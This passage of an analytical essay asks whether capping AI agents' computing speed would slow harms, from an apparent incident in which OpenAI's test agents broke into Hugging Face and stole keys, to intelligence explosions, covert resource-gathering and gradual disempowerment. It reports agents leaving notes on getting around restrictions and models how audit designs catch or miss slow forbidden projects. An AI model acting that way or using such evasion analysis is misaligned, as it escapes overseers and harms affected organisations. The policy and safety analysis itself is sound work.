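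OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents even after the attack was public. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how, three days later, the company learned that its own agents were responsible. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

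OpenAI's speed did matter once it took the signs seriously. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems, starting two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. At k = 10, they would have needed almost 27 hours to reach those secrets if computing speed determined their pace, and staff would have stopped them about 21 hours before that.

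OpenAI has announced clearer rules on which warning signs staff must report and who may stop a test, among other changes. If such rules had been in place on 27 June, staff might well have stopped the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, even with the agents running at full speed and without a cap.

### Harms by duration

The next table applies the same reasoning to harms that take anywhere from seconds to years. The first three rows assume that computing speed determines how fast the harm happens, which gives the cap its greatest possible effect. The last row uses an invented example, with a response time of 3.5 years, which is how long the EU's AI Act took.

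| Duration | Example | Response time | Outcome at k = 10 | Outcome at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An intruder reaches a second computer in 27 seconds, the fastest case CrowdStrike observed | Minutes at best, if an alert reaches someone on duty | 4.5 minutes, probably still too fast for people | 45 minutes, so people could be in time |
| Hours | Agents gain control in several of Hugging Face's clusters in 13 hours | 46 hours | 5.4 days, so people are in time if they notice as early as before | 54 days, with the same condition |
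| Weeks | Agents go from a first shared note to a first command at Hugging Face in 60 days | 68 days until the alert that made OpenAI stop the tests | About 20 months, which helps only if someone understands the signs | About 16 years, with the same condition |
| Years | An AI system gains excessive influence in five years, with computing taking up a tenth of the time | 3.5 years for a new law | 9.5 years, but a law could already pass within five | 54.5 years, but a law could already pass within five |

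The last row assumes that legislators start work as soon as the problem begins. If they noticed it only after three years, the law would come a year and a half too late without a cap. With a tenfold slowdown and the same delay in noticing, it would come three years before the system had gained that much influence.

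## Whether a speed limit would stop AI research from speeding itself up

These outcomes assume that the AI system does not improve. If AI also does AI research, its developer could replace a system slowed tenfold with one that gets far more done at the same speed. A cap that slows agents would slow this research too, but the research might still accelerate.

### The feedback loop

Developers improve AI by using more compute and by writing better software, which here includes training methods, data and the design of the models. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a loop with four steps:

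1. AI systems become able to do all the work of human AI researchers.
2. They improve the software, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones.
3. The larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.
4. The easiest improvements go first, so each one takes more work than the last.

The third step speeds progress up and the fourth slows it down. Forethought illustrates these opposing effects with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Progress slows if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, but accelerates if it needs only 1.5 times as many. The table adds a slowdown factor of k = 10.

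| Doubling | Papers needed (slowing case) | Months at full speed | Months at k = 10 | Papers needed (accelerating case) | Months at full speed | Months at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 45 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 11 |

In the accelerating case, the doublings become so short that infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first. With the slowdown, the same series of doublings would take 80 months, but each doubling would still be shorter than the last.

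The general version is a short equation. Let S be the level of software, a the initial speed of research, and b a number that combines the effects of the larger workforce and the harder problems:

dS/dt = a × S^(1 + b)

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, a × S^b. As software improves, this rate rises if b is positive and falls if b is negative. Slowing research by a constant factor k replaces a with a ÷ k and does not change b, so the capped laboratory takes k times as long to reach any given level of software. If S starts at 1 and b is positive, the explosion arrives at time 1 ÷ (a × b) without the cap and k ÷ (a × b) with it.

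The delay is smaller while people still do part of the research, because the cap does not slow them.

Forethought's models also hold compute constant from the moment AI takes over the research, so a cap that only stopped a laboratory from adding chips would not change the explosion in these models. To slow it, a government would have to cut the laboratory's compute below its existing level.

### The number that decides

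Forethought measures the balance between the two forces by the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. This r is unrelated to the rate in FLOP/s in the earlier formula. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

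The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the efficiency of training with the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from 1.4 and adjusts it five times.

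| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, which made new kinds of algorithm possible | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

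The result is just above the threshold, and several of these adjustments are each large enough to determine which side it falls on. For example, Forethought doubles r to account for capability, as a compromise between experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and productivity studies that suggest 2.5. With 1.7, the final figure would have been about 1.02. Its simulations use values from 0.4 to 3.6 to allow for this uncertainty.

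The simulations begin when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought estimates that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It sees about a 60% chance that software alone would then produce, in under a year, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace. It puts the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%.

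A tenfold slowdown would cut the median initial speed-up from 8 to 0.8, so software would at first improve more slowly than it did in 2020–2024. The later acceleration might be gentle, because each doubling takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much adding researchers in parallel helps. At the median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At the top of both ranges, each takes 26% less.

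At Forethought's median values, most of the danger comes from the initial jump in speed, and a strict enough cap could cancel that jump. At the upper values, the acceleration would soon make up for the slowdown caused by the cap. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its specific numbers.

### When experiments set the pace

Many researchers doubt that AI could speed up this much on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that AI research depends on experiments, which need compute, so even a million brilliant researchers would have to wait for results.

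Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, states this objection with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs. Let K be compute, L the amount of research labour and Y the speed of software progress:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) sets the relative importance of compute, and Davidson uses 0.5. The other parameter, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The formula assumes that σ stays constant whatever the mix of inputs. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and neither input can fully replace the other.

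The maximum speed at fixed compute follows in three steps:

1. Set today's compute and labour to 1, which makes today's speed 1 as well.
2. Let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears.
3. The speed approaches (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to α^(1/ρ) × K.

A study of American manufacturing found a σ of about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, research could never run more than about six times as fast as today, even with unlimited AI researchers. The table gives the speed for several values of ρ, and the last column shows the speed when compute is cut to a tenth.

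| ρ | Speed with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers | With unlimited researchers and a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No maximum | No maximum |

The maximum is proportional to compute, so in this case adding AI researchers could not fully make up for a tight enough cap on research compute. At ρ = −0.4 and a tenth of the compute, unlimited AI researchers would improve software at 57% of today's speed. But at that value of ρ, the shortage of experiments would prevent a lasting acceleration even without a cap. Software would keep improving, but more and more slowly as ideas became harder to find.

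Davidson gives several reasons to think compute is less of a bottleneck in AI research than in a factory. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but the bottleneck argument extrapolates their results over many factors of ten. Their data cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, which fast AI researchers might do in days.

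Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that those models are growing too. He answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed.

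His most important argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and an explosion needs only one that does not depend on large experiments. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would have little effect until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He still puts the chance of an explosion at only 10–40%. He defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

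Part of his case is intuition. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's. He accepts, though, that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum is low.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes, and the size of the response gives σ.

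This method gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers replace each other easily and an explosion is plausible. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, because a given amount of compute can run fewer of these as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

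Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results, and their data are too weak to show which is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not affect their estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would. They also had to guess many of the wages and which chips each company used.

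Both results mostly held when Whitfill and Wu left out some years or used only DeepMind's data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. Using the paper to support either side of the argument requires an assumption about which experiments matter.

### Capping a laboratory instead of a system

In all these models, compute means all the computing a laboratory uses for research, but a rate cap limits each running system separately. Under Aguirre's definition, a single system ends wherever a person significantly changes the input. A laboratory with a million H100 chips for research could therefore divide them among ten separate projects, each at Aguirre's cap of about 100,000 chips, and have its staff select and rewrite the results that pass between them. Each project would obey the cap, and the laboratory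 would use all its chips.

A limit on the laboratory's total research compute would close this gap. Felipe Calero proposes one under the username felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). He is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but wants governments to have a good method ready. His proposal has three parts:

- **A hard cap on research compute.** Each company could use only a fixed amount of compute for research in a year. A company could earn a higher limit by showing that it can manage faster progress safely.
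- **A progressive tax below the cap.** The tax rate would rise as a company approached its limit. Small companies would pay nothing.
- **A cap on single training runs.** This would stop a company from spending its whole allowance on one enormous model.

Calero targets research as a whole because final training runs account for only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest goes to experiments, which he thinks produce most algorithmic improvements. He would count any compute a company controls if the results benefit its research, including compute used for failed experiments and for AI services bought from others.

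Companies could get around the cap by splitting into several legal entities or labeling research as customer service. Calero suggests that regulators subtract the compute a company uses for customers from all the compute it owns, then compare the result with the amount it declares for research. A cap on each company would also restrict only the leaders, so others could catch up, and published discoveries would keep spreading.

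A yearly allowance of computation is still a speed limit. An allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year is an average rate of 3.2 x 10^19 FLOP/s, and a company that uses all of it each year will have used 10^28 FLOP after ten years.

### How much a smaller budget slows research

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A, an agreement that would hold back AI software while the stock of chips grew. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, after compute had grown a hundredfold, an explosion would be 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. In 2040, the same explosion might take less than a day.

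The same estimate suggests that a cap that cut research compute by a factor of ten would slow research by a factor of five. If that ratio holds for every factor of ten, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.7.

| Cut in research compute | Length of an explosion that would have taken one year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 years |
| 10 times | 5 years |
| 100 times | 25 years |

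In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts its compute for improving AI by a factor of about 3.4. The company would then need about two years and four months to make the progress it would otherwise make in one year.

A tenfold cut in compute causes a fivefold delay because a laboratory can drop its least useful work first. If every computation ran ten times slower instead, the delay could reach tenfold. But the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of adding compute, and its estimate may not hold for cuts. If large experiments are the bottleneck, a cut would delay research more than the table suggests.

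None of these cuts would change whether research accelerates. To hold the pace steady, a regulator would have to keep tightening the cap. If the power of 0.7 and Forethought's median values both hold, research compute would have to fall by about 5% each time software doubled, or by about 35% at the upper values. Without an initial cut, software would double roughly every 11 days at the median, so the regulator would need a fast and reliable measure of progress. Forethought mentions steady exponential growth as a possible policy aim but does not propose reaching it this way.

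A cap can also slow the growth of compute without stopping it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress, using OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI with an 80% chance would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

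These delays are long because the model treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, so the forecast is not evidence that a cap would prevent one. If they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, nearly as much as without them. If a cap stopped the growth of compute, software in their model would still improve, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

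### How strong the loop is now

AI already does part of the research, so economists can try to measure the loop before it is complete. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much gains in AI capability must improve research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score of AI models' overall ability.

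One turn of the loop illustrates the calculation. Suppose researchers make training 2.7 times as efficient. Based on past data, this raises the index by about 6.5 points. Past data also suggest that research effort has to grow by a factor of 2.7 to keep progress going at the same pace. The better AI must therefore make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive for each point on the index.

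Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since AI coding agents appeared. At 9%, a gain of 6.5 points makes research only about 1.8 times as productive, so the loop speeds up research but cannot keep it accelerating on its own. They also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which differ widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave about 4 times. The 15% is just as uncertain. It assumes that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. If that were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop, at 9%,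 would already be strong enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and with capability gains alone, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

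Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, with 1 as the threshold for acceleration. The return is 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. He asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued, so his results are consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak today.

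Neither of his conditions includes the amount of compute, so if he is right, a constant cap would delay an explosion but not prevent one. But his model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiments, which are the main reason to expect a ceiling.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Companies could supply much of the missing data, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and what they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI for research.

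A company could test whether experiments limit how fast AI research can go by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this test ideal but expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of extra staff or, more cheaply still, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

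Measuring ρ would require very large differences in labour. With ten times the researchers and the same compute, the formula predicts a speed of 2.4 if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 if it is 0, a gap that ordinary variation between projects could easily hide. With a thousand times the researchers, the predictions are 4.9 and 32. A company couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could vary the number of AI agents that much once they can do the work.

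A company could test a cap similarly by giving some teams a tenth of the usual compute for experiments and AI agents. If those teams took about five times as long as the others to reach the same improvement, the AI Futures Project's estimate would hold for cuts as well as increases. The trial would need several rounds of improvement, with each team using the AI it had just improved. If even the capped teams made each equal gain in less time than the one before, a constant cap would only postpone the explosion.

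## Whether slow agents can build up resources and influence

An AI system could also become more powerful without better software, by gathering money, customers, access to computers and people's trust. Having some of these makes it easier to get more, so a small amount can grow into a large one. How far a rate cap would prevent this depends on how much of the growth requires the agent to think.

### Growth with and without thought

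Resources compound when the gains produce further gains, as when an investor leaves interest in an account. At a yearly growth rate g, the amount after t years is:

**amount = starting amount × (1 + g)^t**

An investment with an annual return of g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, which is about ten years at 7%. A million dollars invested at 7% a year grows to $7.6 million in 30 years however slowly its owner thinks, so a cap on computing speed does not affect this kind of growth.

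Other growth takes work, such as writing software for customers, negotiating contracts or choosing better investments. Let p be the growth that needs no thought and a the extra growth that the agent's work adds at full speed. If the extra growth is proportional to the work, a slowdown factor of k leaves a total rate of

g = p + a ÷ k

The table uses 7% for p and an invented figure of 20% for a.

| Slowdown factor (k) | Growth per year | Time to double | $1 million after 30 years |
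|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.9 years | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | 9% | 8 years | $13 million |
| 100 | 7.2% | 10 years | $8.1 million |

The first tenfold slowdown removes most of the growth, and a second removes much less because nearly all the remaining growth comes from the investment itself. The growth in the first row is unrealistic over 30 years, since good opportunities run out and competitors copy whatever works.

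A slowed agent with money could also pay people to think for it. A cap on AI computing would not slow a law firm or a team of engineers, so an agent that hired them would depend less on its own speed. But the agent would need someone's cooperation at every step. Today, the money would also have to be in the name of a person or company that could take it back.

### Growing more slowly than everyone else

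Influence often depends on how much an agent has compared with others. If it starts with a share s of all wealth and grows at rate g while everyone else's wealth grows at rate m, its share after t years is

s(1 + g)^t ÷ [s(1 + g)^t + (1 − s)(1 + m)^t]

The share rises if g is above m and falls if g is below m. The next table uses the growth rates from the example above, with the agent starting with 1% of all wealth.

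| Slowdown factor (k) | Agent's growth | Share after 30 years if others grow 3% a year | Share after 30 years if others grow 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 84% | 57% |
| 10 | 9% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

At k = 100, an agent in a fast-growing economy multiplies its money by eight but ends up with a smaller share of the total. Its cumulative work also keeps rising for 30 years. In a slowly growing economy, the same agent more than triples its share while doing little. This could happen partly because people spend most of what they earn, whereas an agent could reinvest everything left after paying for its computing.

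The cap would also affect m, because many people and companies use AI to earn money. If it slowed all the AI systems it covered equally, the agent would lose ground only to people and companies that relied less on AI and to any systems exempt from the cap.

A slow agent's falling share of total wealth protects people only when the agent has to outspend others to get what it needs. For example, richer rivals can outbid it for a company or a piece of land. But if the agent needs a fixed sum, such as the rent for a particular data centre, it can save until it has enough, provided the price does not rise as fast as its savings.

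### How a slowdown changes the chance of discovery

If an agent gathers resources against its operators' wishes, people may discover it and stop it. How a slowdown affects the chance of discovery depends on what leads to the discovery. For example, a forbidden project of 100 actions might take ten months at full speed and 100 months at k = 10.

If each action carries its own risk, for example because it affects someone who might complain, the total risk depends only on the number of actions, not on how many months they take. If the risk comes with each month, as with regular audits, a slow project gives auditors more chances to discover it. A slow project may never be investigated if people look only into unusually busy periods.

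| What carries the risk | Illustrative chance of discovery | Total at full speed | Total at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1% per action | 63% | 63% |
| Each month | 2% per month | 18% | 87% |
| Only rapid activity | 20% in any month with more than five actions | 89% | 0% |

Real organisations usually face a mixture of these risks. If all three applied to this project independently, the chance of discovery would be 97% at full speed and 95% at k = 10, so the slowdown would make almost no difference.

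A government's rate cap could therefore lose some of its benefit if companies kept relying on alarms for sudden bursts of activity. Companies would also need regular inspections and records that add up an agent's activity over years.

The 87% in the table also depends on the auditors staying equally alert for more than eight years. If their monthly chance of finding the project started at 2% and halved every year, their total chance of finding it would not exceed about 38%, however long the project ran.

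### Two slow operations by people

People have carried out secret projects that lasted for years. In one, an attacker using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used in many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the attacker's first, harmless contribution to 29 October 2021 and the first release with the backdoor to 24 February 2024. The attacker spent the almost 28 months between them earning trust. A developer discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the release.

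The second case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. In a joint advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) reports signs that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for "at least five years". The targets included water, transport, energy and communications systems, according to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024).

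Both cases show that organisations can fail for years to notice a patient opponent working at human speed. AI agents capped at human speed would still be fast enough for projects of this length.

The cases are weaker evidence about how likely such a project is to succeed, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed early or remain undiscovered. If defenders had a 5% chance each month of finding an intrusion, about one in 20 intrusions would still last five years, so a group that broke into many organisations would probably keep access to a few.

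The XZ Utils attack also shows that a slow effort can run out of time. Five days after the malicious release, another developer proposed a change to related software that would apparently have defeated the attack, and the project accepted it on 5 March. An attacker who had needed several more months might have been too late.

Neither case shows that an AI agent could do the same. The people involved could remember their goals from year to year and correct their own mistakes. They also had no operator who could read their records or switch them off. An AI agent's operator can usually do both, although in 2026 OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing.

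### Influence that no agent plans

People could also lose influence to AI without any agent trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary competition could cause this loss. A version of the paper, *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and both depend on people's work. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting does, and that people overlook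 it because they have never seen what happens without it.

AI that did most work better and more cheaply could remove it in four steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because competitors that do so gain an advantage.
2. Wages become a smaller share of income, so people have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
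4. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for more AI, and more of them replace their workers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people become richer while their share of economic power falls, like the heavily slowed agent in the fast-growing economy. For example, if the economy grew twentyfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would still double. In their extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

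All of this can happen openly, so better detection would not stop it. A rate cap would slow it only if AI became so slow that companies preferred to keep their workers. Aguirre's cap is far too high for that, since thousands of companies could each run ordinary AI systems well below it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI work to be "far too fast, large and complex" for people to oversee, and a strict cap would reduce its speed but not its complexity.

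Critics doubt that competition alone would take power away from everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that people would still own companies and shares after wages disappeared, and that AI could invest for them. Governments could also tax what AI systems earned. If AI systems earned 90% of all income and governments gave half of that to people, people would still receive 55% of the total.

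The notes predict that power would instead concentrate among the few people who own most of the capital or run governments and AI companies. If developers solve alignment, the notes rate all of humanity losing power as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This objection holds only if owners keep control of what they own. The British government collects taxes in the name of the king, who has little say in how it spends them. People whose AI systems managed all their investments could end up in a similar position, especially if they no longer understood the businesses they owned. They would also rely on courts and governments to protect their property, even though those governments no longer needed their support.

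The notes also describe a version of the argument that their writer found more convincing than expected. In this version, people gradually come to accept that AI systems spend some resources on their own aims, and prefer AI products that play down the risks. Careful investors keep their share for a while, but they are a shrinking minority. This requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. According to the notes, AI might not stay that way, since people would have millions of very capable AI systems working on alignment.

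*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the paper gives no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. American and Chinese systems, for example, seem unlikely to cooperate much. But the paper's argument explicitly does not rely on coordination, and rivalry between the two countries could give each a reason to replace people sooner. The post's other objection is harder to answer. Developers can already copy advanced models cheaply, so many people may own capable AI, and their competing interests would limit what any one group could do.

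Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' paper for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also resist by forming movements, demanding new laws and turning against technologies they see as a threat, and the resulting conflicts can slow a trend or reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that growing economic power would help companies shape policy and public opinion, which makes resistance harder but does not rule it out.

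A slowdown would help more if Jedlička is right, because opposition takes time to organise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to understand a gradual problem better as it develops and to respond more effectively. However, they would need to respond while they still had some bargaining power. A strike is not a serious threat to a company that can replace its workers with AI the next day. Extra years would therefore help most if they came before AI could do most jobs.

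### When a newer model takes over

A single agent that planned to build up influence over decades would face another obstacle, because companies keep replacing their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, on 14 October. *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts the model's run at less than six months.

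Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company withdraws a generally available model from the API, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Retirement also affects only the copies a company runs itself, so anyone who has downloaded a published model can keep running it as long as they have suitable computers.

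Users can delay a retirement too. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), the company withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, then brought it back because some paying customers wanted more time and preferred it to the newer one. OpenAI later set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026, but let business and education customers use GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. GPT-4o gained those extra months because people were attached to it, without having to plan anything.

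Still, a long project would probably have to survive several changes of model. If a developer replaced its model every six months, a project as long as the XZ Utils operation would go through four replacements, and a five-year project would go through nine. The table shows how likely the original aim is to survive every replacement, given different chances that each new model continues to pursue it.

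| Chance that each new model carries on the aim | 28-month project, four replacements | Five-year project, nine replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 90% | 66% | 39% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

A rate cap would make this obstacle larger. A project that needs six months of computing at full speed could just fit within one model's lifetime, but at k = 10 it would take five years and need nine successful handovers. Developers could reduce the number of handovers by keeping models in use for longer, while a law that made models expire would increase it. Frequent replacement also has a drawback, because an agent that expects to be replaced has a reason to act early.

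Whether a successor pursues the same aim as the agent it replaces depends mainly on where that aim came from. An aim that the operator wants is easily passed on. If a company tells an agent to increase sales, for example, it will probably give the next model the same instruction, along with the same accounts and records.

An aim the operator does not want has fewer ways to pass from one model to the next. A new model might pick it up from notes left by the old one, as some of OpenAI's agents did with notes about getting around their restrictions. It might also develop the same aim independently, because developers often train successive models in similar ways. But a developer that noticed the aim would try to train it out of the next model.

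Traits can also spread between models through public text. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and later models were trained on those posts. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. A style of conversation can therefore outlast the model it came from, but this is weak evidence that a long-term goal would. Sydney also needed a prompt to reappear, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

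Gradual disempowerment can happen even if no model passes its aims on to the next. A company that replaced its accountants with GPT-5.5 would want the same work from GPT-6 Astra, and would have no more reason than before to rehire the accountants.

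## How long agents can stay on course

Much of an accountant's work is short, repeated jobs, so AI could do it without following one plan for more than a few hours. Translating a large program or running a research project is harder because each step depends on many earlier ones. A slow agent can build up such a project over months only if its earlier work is still correct and the agent can still find and use it.

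### What METR's time horizons measure

The usual evidence on how far agents get before they fail comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the rest.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any length of task, measured in human working time.
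4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those levels.

A horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so an agent that solves 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times. An agent with a short horizon can keep doing such tasks for as long as it runs, which adds up to a lot of work.

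| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

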